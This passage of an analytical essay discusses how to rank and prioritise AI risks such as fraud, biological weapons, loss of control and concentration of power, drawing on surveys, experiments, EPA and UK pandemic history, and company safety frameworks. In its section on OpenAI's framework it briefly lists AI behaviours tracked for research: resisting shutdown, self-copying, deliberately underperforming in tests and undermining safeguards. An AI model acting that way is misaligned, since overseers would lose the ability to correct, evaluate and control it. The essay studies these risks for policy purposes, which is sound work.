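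The 0.85 for political harms therefore means that the average rank of the people they affected was about 8.2. This causes several problems.

- Averaging the ranks treats the step from workers to users as equal to the step from government to the general public. Vei and colleagues chose ordinal data to avoid assuming such distances.
- "Severity" depends only on who is harmed. A misleading advert that annoys the general public counts as more severe than an accident that kills a worker.
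- The score does not measure how concentrated the harm is, although Vei and colleagues describe it that way. If a kind of harm affects only workers, it scores (5 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.5. If it affects all nine groups equally often, the average rank is also 5 and the score is the same.
- The number of incidents drops out of the formula, so a kind of harm with ten incidents can rank above one with ten thousand.

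Vei and colleagues tested their ranking by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the order of the harms barely changed. The top and bottom of the list also remained stable after they deleted 80% of the annotations. An alphabetical list would have passed both tests, so they show that the ranking is stable but not that it measures severity. In a harsher test, they looked for the highest and lowest scores that any order of the groups could produce, and the score for political harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a judgement about whose injuries matter most, which the incident data cannot provide.

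A regulator that has openly decided which groups it most wants to protect could still use the scores to see which kinds of reported harm fall on those groups most often.

### When a single ranking is sound

A single ranking can avoid all of these faults if it meets the following conditions.

1. It states what it measures, such as deaths if the event happens or expected losses over five years, and every risk on the list uses the same measure and period.
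2. The measure has real distances, as money and deaths do. If it has only ordered levels, each risk must be at least as likely as the one below it to reach every level or a worse one.
3. The order stays the same under every set of weights that the people relying on it consider reasonable.
4. The order stays the same under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows.
5. The quality of the evidence appears separately and does not raise or lower the score.

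AI-enabled scams in one country could be ranked on a single scale. Suppose fake investment videos cost victims £200 million to £300 million a year, cloned voices £40 million to £60 million, and fake online shops £5 million to £10 million. These losses are all measured in pounds and the ranges don't overlap, so the order is clear. Someone might give extra weight to the distress of hearing a relative's voice beg for money, but the order would change only if they counted each pound lost to voice cloning as more than three times as bad as a pound lost to a fake investment.

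## Whether rankings distort attention and spending

A ranking can be perfectly sound and still lead people to neglect something important. Critics of ranking AI risks have three separate worries.

- Crowding out: the risk at the top takes attention, laws and money away from the rest.
- Measurability bias: people work on the risks they can test or count, wherever those risks stand on the list.
- Fixation: people prepare for the scenario that put a risk high on the list, and then a different version of it happens.

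### The argument that extinction crowds out present harms

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

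Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument more fully in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can't study everything, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a global priority, less lawmaking, research and public attention will go to biased decisions, privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. They also think extinction from superintelligent AI is extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, and automating all of that would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

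Some critics compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is scored as infinitely bad, it outranks everything else however unlikely it is, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. This is a good objection to infinite scores, but a finite score can have much the same effect. A 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths is 8 million expected deaths, enough to put extinction above nearly any present harm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the probability of extinction, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

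Even when resources are limited, concern about one AI risk can help work on another. If a government opens a testing institute because it fears extinction, and the institute also studies scams, work on scams benefits. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* claims more generally that concerns about AI tend to reinforce each other.

### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

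Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

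The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

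In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% interval at about −0.2 to +0.4, so this experiment is good evidence against a large fall but not against a small one.

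Extinction warnings may also divert less public attention than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

This evidence doesn't show what happens to budgets. A participant can rate two risks as high, but a minister can't spend the same £10 million on two programmes. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while lobbyists and campaigners can press legislators for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it applies to funding and regulation. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come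 at the expense of present ones.

Crowding out can happen inside a government. The British public inquiry into COVID-19 found that officials had paused some pandemic planning in 2018 and 2019 because the government needed staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Pandemic influenza was already at or near the top of the national risk list, but its high rank did little to stop the government from moving staff to a task with a closer deadline.

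### How papers, laws and money are divided

Figures on spending are scarce. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, argues that the field gets much less philanthropic money than climate change, which received roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. As a funder, it has an interest in saying that its field needs more money, and the comparison doesn't show how spending is divided among AI risks.

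In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on safety grew from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Papers on ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, grew from 318 to 1,213, or from about 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics research therefore grew slightly faster than the conferences overall, and safety research grew much faster than both. At the conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. These counts also can't show whether ethics research would have grown more if safety had attracted fewer researchers.

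Most of the safety research was not mainly about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. This work may help prevent a catastrophe, but it can also make customer-service chatbots more reliable.

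Silva's main concern is racial harm. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva concludes that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Silva acknowledges that part of this result comes from the definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. But the definitions don't explain all of it. Several papers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and their authors presented this as an ethics issue even though a safety measure had caused the harm. The same dispute about whose security counts occurs in strategic studies, and it affects which risks get listed before anyone ranks them.

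The best data on legislation come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which covers 684 American federal documents on AI up to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency guidance. The table shows the categories closest to the four example risks. "Detailed" means a document sets out explicit measures against the risk instead of mentioning it in a few sentences.

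| Risk | Category | Documents that mention it | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Biological weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Biological weapons | Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Concentration of power | Power centralization | 21 (3%) | 1 |

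Discrimination appears in 87 documents and privacy in 184, compared with 38 for AI that pursues its own goals, so it would be hard to argue that fear of rogue AI has crowded everything else out of federal policy. The number of documents fits how well each risk is understood better than it fits the experts' severity ratings. Fraud is the best understood of the four risks and gets the most documents, and the two poorly understood risks get the fewest. The experts ranked power centralization fourth in severity and fraud outside the top five.

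Four risks are too few to establish a pattern, and Hung and colleagues list several limits of the data. A narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order, and the collection leaves out general laws such as fraud statutes, which cover scams whether or not the criminal used AI. A language model classified the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished checking its reliability. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* nevertheless reports broadly similar results. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they cover 29 risks. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero.

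### Working on what can be tested

An AI company's safety framework describes which dangers the company will watch for and what it will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine track only two to four kinds of risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't explain why they include some risks and leave out others, and none publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it identifies. In OpenAI's framework, one of the criteria for tracking a risk is that it can be measured.

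There is a decent reason for that criterion. A company can test whether a model finds flaws in software and delay release if it does too well, but it can't test before release whether the model will help a small group take over a country ten years later. A threshold that nobody can measure would never stop a release, so it might only reassure people.

But the same preference appears in research, where nobody has to decide whether to release a system. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's study use automated measurements, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Around 1% study people, and fewer than 1% examine systems in use.

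In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked at 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance.

Strauss and colleagues mostly blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms customers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the universities' share was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also point out that academics often can't get records of how people use AI systems. Academics therefore study what they can access.

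A severity ranking doesn't cause this bias and might help correct it. Without one, a company can track only the risks its engineers know how to test, and nobody will notice what it omits. The experts' ratings at least show that power centralization and false information, which few companies test for, should be considered. The danger is in ranking risks by test results, which leaves out any risk that has no test.

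### Britain's preparations for influenza

Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks since it first published a risk register in 2008. In the 2017 edition, the estimated death toll was 20,000 to 750,000 for an influenza pandemic and up to 100 for a new infectious disease, which was a separate entry. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

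According to the inquiry's report on preparedness, the emphasis on influenza affected planning. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. It was based on the assumption that the virus would inevitably spread, so officials planned to cope with large numbers of sick and dead people rather than to stop transmission. They stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza but not against coronaviruses. They had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and they had not properly considered lockdowns.

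Officials had a chance to notice the problem in February 2016, when they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about contact tracing and quarantine, but little changed as a result. South Korea had suffered a real MERS outbreak in 2015 and had built up its testing and tracing by the time COVID-19 arrived.

This is the best evidence for fixation, but it doesn't show that Britain should have ranked pandemics lower. The country was right to expect a pandemic, and some of its preparation proved useful. Officials based the emergency Coronavirus Act of 2020 on a draft influenza bill. The mistake was to let a single scenario represent the whole category, and a mild one represent every other new disease.

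A ranking of AI risks could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a government ranked AI help with biological weapons first because it was worried about novices using chatbots. It might pay for better chatbot filters and overlook trained biologists who use specialised design software. Richards and colleagues give an example in which the response to one risk makes another worse. Limits on releasing models openly might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could make it harder to break up monopolies.

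### The Environmental Protection Agency's rankings

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the longest official experience with ranking different kinds of risk. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, had about 75 agency managers and specialists compare 31 environmental problems, from pesticides to global warming. They published the results in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

They judged cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage, and damage to things like property and recreation separately instead of producing a single ranking, because they had no agreed way to combine the four. They relied heavily on their own judgement where data were poor, and they left out how easy or expensive each problem would be to fix.

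The results did not match the agency's priorities. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, tied for first place on cancer. The EPA estimated at the time that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year, but put little effort into addressing it. Toxic waste sites received a great deal of money but ranked as a medium or low risk on most measures. Opinion polls showed nearly the reverse order, with the public very worried about chemical waste and little concerned about indoor air. The EPA's staff concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks.

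Thomas's successor, William Reilly, had the agency's outside scientific advisers review the exercise. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended that the EPA focus its efforts where they could reduce risk most, and take ecological damage as seriously as damage to health. The advisers also criticised the list of 31 problems for following the agency's own programmes and mixing pollutants with their sources. They sorted problems into broad groups of higher and lower risk rather than ranking each one.

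Spending changed much less than the reports recommended. In 1986 Congress had renewed Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, with $8.5 billion over five years, and it kept giving the programme well over $1 billion a year through the 1990s. Radon got a small fraction of that. More than 20 states made similar comparisons, but most of the EPA's budget followed laws that Congress had written for particular problems. The agency also had little legal power over the air inside people's homes.

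This should reassure people who fear that an official ranking will quickly pull money towards whatever ranks first, but it is just as discouraging for anyone who hopes a ranking will correct a bad budget. The example covers only one agency, in a country where the legislature controls spending closely. A private foundation with a single committee could follow a ranking much faster, which could improve or worsen its spending.

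The public also had some reason to rank buried chemicals above radon. A company that buries chemicals near a school endangers people who never agreed to the risk, while radon is natural and a homeowner can test for it cheaply.

### Ranking after deliberation

If experts and the public rank risks differently, it matters whether the differences persist after careful thought. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure to find out. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure and a test case of 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school.

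1. Participants read a short summary of each risk in a standard format, with figures for things like deaths and injuries and a rating of how well scientists understand it.
2. Each person puts the risks in order of overall concern.
3. Each person also says how much each attribute matters, and the researchers calculate the order that those weights imply.
4. The participants discuss the risks in small groups and agree on a group ranking.
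5. Everyone ranks the risks again privately.

Comparing the order people choose with the order their weights imply checks whether they rank risks by what they say they care about.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tried this with 218 risk managers. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. Different groups also produced similar orders, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can happen because some risks are worse in several ways at once. If one risk causes the most deaths and the most injuries, a parent who cares mainly about deaths and one who cares mainly about injuries will both rank it worst. Consistency and agreement were lower for the set of risks that the researchers called high-variance.

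Risk managers compare dangers for a living, so they might agree more easily than other people would. Later researchers used the method with members of the public, who ranked ten threats to the United States, including tornadoes, cyberattacks and a terrorist nuclear bomb. The participants agreed fairly well on the rankings and were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism.

It is less clear how much the information changes people's minds. In another study, laypeople and experts ranked 28 hazards from food and everyday products. Laypeople were more worried than experts about pesticides and genetically modified food, and less worried about bacteria. Laypeople who had read detailed descriptions had stable views, but apparently not because of the descriptions, since a separate group of 118 who had not read them produced much the same order.

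Nobody could yet fill in the summaries equally well for every AI risk. A summary of fraud could give yearly losses, but participants would have to rank concentration of power mostly by guessing.

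## How to set priorities without a complete ranking

A committee that can't rank concentration of power against other AI risks without guessing doesn't have to complete the ranking. It can rank only the pairs of risks that its evidence settles and use other methods to decide what to do about the rest.

### Partial ranking

The simplest rule is to rank one risk above another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. The ratings below are illustrative and run from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. "Nearness" is how soon serious harm could begin. The grid leaves out type because types have no order, and comprehension because poor evidence about a harm doesn't make the harm worse.

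| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Nearness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled fraud | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| AI help with biological weapons | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The rule ranks two of the six pairs. Biological weapons go above concentration of power because the two are equally severe and equally likely, but a biological attack could come sooner. Loss of control also goes above concentration of power because it is equally likely, more severe and nearer in time. The rule leaves the other four pairs unranked. Fraud is more likely and nearer than the other three risks but less severe, and loss of control is more severe than biological weapons but further off.

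Even this short list depends on the exact ratings and dimensions used. Raising the likelihood of concentration of power from 2 to 3 would leave no pair settled. Adding another dimension, such as how hard the harm would be to undo, can also unsettle a pair, but it can't change which risk ranks higher in a pair that stays settled. If ratings were random and never tied, one of two risks would be worse on every dimension 25% of the time with three dimensions (2 × 0.5³), but only about 6% of the time with five.

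The rule needs no weights and no arithmetic on ordinal scales. People who accept the ratings will also accept the two settled pairs, even if they weigh severity and likelihood differently.

### Matching the response to the kind of ignorance

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn (2002) sort risks partly by what people don't know about them. They name six classes after figures and stories from the ancient Greek world and give each its own strategy.

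| Class | Pattern | Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sword of Damocles | Enormous damage, low probability, both fairly well known | Reduce the possible damage |
| Cyclops | Enormous damage, probability unknown | Find out the probability and prepare for emergencies |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Take precautions and do research |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage | Contain the source and find substitutes |
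| Cassandra | Probable and severe, but so delayed that people ignore it | Build a sense of long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Small by expert estimates, but frightening to the public | Build trust through public discussion |

AI help with biological weapons is closest to the Cyclops class, since scientists know that pathogens can kill millions but can't estimate the chance of an attack. Loss of control fits the Pythia class, although its worst outcome would be as irreversible as any in the Pandora's box class. Slow concentration of power resembles the Cassandra class, except that nobody has shown it to be probable. Fraud fits none of the six classes, because Klinke and Renn leave common, limited and well-understood risks to ordinary regulation.

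Renn later helped the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation based in Switzerland, develop a simpler scheme, which it published in 2005.

- A simple risk has a clear cause and a clear remedy, so routine rules are enough. Cloned-voice fraud is fairly close to this, because a bank can telephone a customer before it releases a large payment.
- A complex risk has causes that are hard to trace but that experts can model. The strategy is to use the best expertise available and add safety margins. The share of all fraud that is due to AI is a complex question.
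- An uncertain risk lacks the evidence for a reliable estimate. The strategy is precaution, which means containment, small reversible steps and the ability to recover from surprises. Biological weapons and loss of control both belong here.
- An ambiguous risk is one where people disagree about what the evidence means or which outcomes are acceptable. The strategy is discussion among those affected. Two people can agree on an AI company's market share and disagree about whether it threatens democracy.

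This approach distinguishes missing facts from disputed values, so it is more useful than the chart from Willis and colleagues at RAND, which only separates weak evidence from good. More laboratory trials might clarify the risk from biological weapons, but they wouldn't settle how much private power a democracy should tolerate.

Neither scheme determines how much money each risk should get, and both can be abused. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and an AI company could likewise try to get a simple risk classified as ambiguous so that regulators hold discussions instead of making rules.

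### When to pay for research first

Research is worth paying for when it could change a decision, and economists can estimate how much it is worth. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of biology software would help terrorists. Safeguards cost £40 million and would prevent £300 million of expected harm if the software would help terrorists, but none if it wouldn't.

- If the agency buys the safeguards now, its expected gain is 0.2 × £300 million − £40 million = £20 million.
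- If it first pays £5 million for a study that gives the right answer, it buys the safeguards only when they are needed. Its expected gain is 0.2 × (£300 million − £40 million) − £5 million = £47 million.

Even if the study gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would still bring the expected gain to about £30 million.

But suppose the agency was already 90% sure. After a reassuring result from the 80% accurate study, it should still think the suspicion is about 69% likely to be right, and the safeguards would still be worth buying. The agency would buy them whatever the study found, so the study would waste money. A more exact count of cloned-voice scams might be a waste for the same reason, if banks should phone customers whatever the count.

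The harm may come before the research is finished. Suppose the perfect study takes a year. The agency should buy the safeguards immediately if, assuming the suspicion is right, there is more than about a 52% chance that the harm arrives within that year. If the harm were ten times as large, a chance of about 5% would be enough. Waiting for research is therefore hardest to defend when the harm would be sudden and enormous, as it would be in the worst forms of loss of control.

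The agency can often put inexpensive or temporary safeguards in place while a study runs. Repeating the 153-novice trial with the models of late 2026 would be worth funding this way, because the result could change how strictly companies filter biological questions. For concentration of power, tracking the gap between private and public AI systems would be an inexpensive start.

### Measures that work in many scenarios

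Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a proposed plan rather than a forecast. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures, look for the ones where it fails, and change it until it does acceptably in nearly all the futures. They don't need to agree on how probable each future is.

The table gives invented figures for the share of harm that each of four measures would remove in each of four futures. A minus sign means the measure makes the harm worse.

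| Measure | Wave of fraud | Biological attack | Loss of control | Seizure of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks telephone before large payments | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Firms screen orders for synthetic DNA | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside inspectors work inside AI companies | 5% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| The state uses AI to watch all online activity | 20% | 30% | 10% | −50% |

Suppose "acceptable" means removing at least 10% of the harm in every future. No single measure does this. The inspectors fall short only on fraud, so an analyst would add the telephone calls, and the two together meet the threshold.

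State surveillance helps in three of the futures but does great damage in the fourth. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives a similar example. AI surveillance might catch people who are engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, and it could upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where countries hide their weapons. Someone who looked only at the top risk on a list could easily miss that a measure against it might make other risks worse.

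Liu and colleagues treat risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where the hazard is the source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the contact between the two. They think researchers concentrate too much on hazards. Suppose four hazards of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 all act through the same weakness. Removing the largest hazard lowers total risk by 40%, but halving the shared weakness lowers it by 50% and doesn't require knowing which hazard is largest.

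It is hard to find a weakness that all four AI risks share. Hospital beds help a country withstand a virus, for example, but a coup calls for other protections, such as independent courts. Liu and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn that a simple technical fix can give policymakers a false sense of security. Policymakers who fund AI alignment research, for example, might feel that they have dealt with AI.

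### Tiers at OpenAI and in the EU code

AI companies mostly sort risks into tiers and treat all the risks in a tier alike. One of the two lists in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Tracked Categories, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its major models for these and has set two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development too.

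OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and could not have been brought about in the same way with 2021 tools. Risks that don't meet these criteria can go on a second list, the Research Categories. These include a model's ability to act alone for long periods, copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberately underperform in tests, and undermine its own safeguards. For these risks, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen and developing better tests. This is a sensible way to treat poorly understood risks, which the measurability requirement would otherwise exclude altogether.

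The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code |
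| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled fraud | On neither list | Not one of the four |
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Listed |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; most other parts under research | Listed |
| Concentration of power | On neither list | Not one of the four, but named as an example to consider |

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also puts the burden of proof on the company. Signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Poor understanding of a risk is therefore a reason to do more work on it.

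OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers the same four risks. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI describes both its approach to that risk and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

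OpenAI soon had to apply a tier before it had good evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Many research tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. By 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

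OpenAI added protection before it finished measuring the danger, which is a good answer to the worry that research comes too late. However, this approach only works for a danger that already has a threshold, and OpenAI has none for concentration of power.

The rules have been slower to change. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising the update. In late September it was working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before training continues, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) uses the same three Tracked Categories. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

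### Where the weights go

Critics can fairly object that these methods either leave the hard choices open or hide the weights. The partial ranking doesn't help anyone decide whether to prioritize fraud or biological weapons. In robust decision making, the weights are hidden in what counts as "acceptable", since someone has to decide that removing 10% of fraud and 10% of a pandemic are both good enough.

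Sorting risks into tiers still involves weighing deaths against financial losses, because the definition of severe harm sets a threshold for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that means 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, the implied rate is $100 million per death. The threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which implies $20 million per death. The rubric in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues implied only $100,000 per death. Financial harm therefore reaches the top level far more easily in the survey than in OpenAI's frameworks. Because the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts losses from a single incident, a million small scams might never reach its threshold, however large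 their combined losses.

No method can remove the choice between money and lives, but these methods seem to reduce how often anyone has to make it. It also seems easier to argue productively about one decision than about a set of weights that must hold for every risk. But a ministry that makes each choice separately, like the one that had to choose between reducing fraud and preventing deaths, can still contradict itself. Officials should record the exchange rate between money and lives that each decision implies, and compare the rates from year to year.

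### Ranking actions

Budgets pay for actions, so it often makes more sense to rank actions than risks. The figures below are invented, and the last column gives the expected harm prevented per pound.

| Action | Yearly expected harm from the risk | Cost | Share of harm removed | Harm prevented per £1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank telephone calls (fraud) | £300 million | £10 million | 20% | £6.00 |
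| DNA order screening (biological weapons) | £600 million | £20 million | 15% | £4.50 |
| Control research (loss of control) | £900 million | £50 million | 2% | £0.36 |
| Legal limits on official use of AI (concentration of power) | Unknown | £5 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three actions are in the reverse order of the risks. With £30 million, a government should pay for the telephone calls and the screening, even though loss of control is the largest of the risks that have an estimate.

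Analysts have often compared the costs and benefits of reducing the risk of ordinary disasters. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Mechler's 2016 review of decades of studies found benefits typically about four times the costs. The same article estimates the benefit of halving all catastrophic risks that are not purely natural over the next century. This avoids ranking the risks, but no ministry can buy a programme that halves them all. The estimate therefore supports spending more on the whole group but doesn't help divide the money among the risks.

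Ranking actions still requires knowing how big the risks are. In the table, control research would rank above DNA screening if the expected harm from loss of control exceeded £11.25 billion a year, which is 12.5 times the estimate. The evidence on loss of control is too weak to rule out an error that large.

The difference between risks can also be so large that the cost of reducing them hardly matters. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives a hypothetical example of two extinction risks, one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and the other with a 1 in 10 billion chance. Cutting the first by a tenth would do 20,000 times as much good as halving the second. If AI risks differed that much, finding the largest one would be worth a great deal of effort, but nobody has estimates good enough to show whether they do.

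Nobody can put a number on the effect of the legal limits in the last row, but an official can work backwards from their cost. To do as well as DNA screening, a £5 million measure would have to prevent £22.5 million of expected harm a year. People who can't agree on the probability of a coup may still agree on whether the limits could plausibly prevent that much harm.
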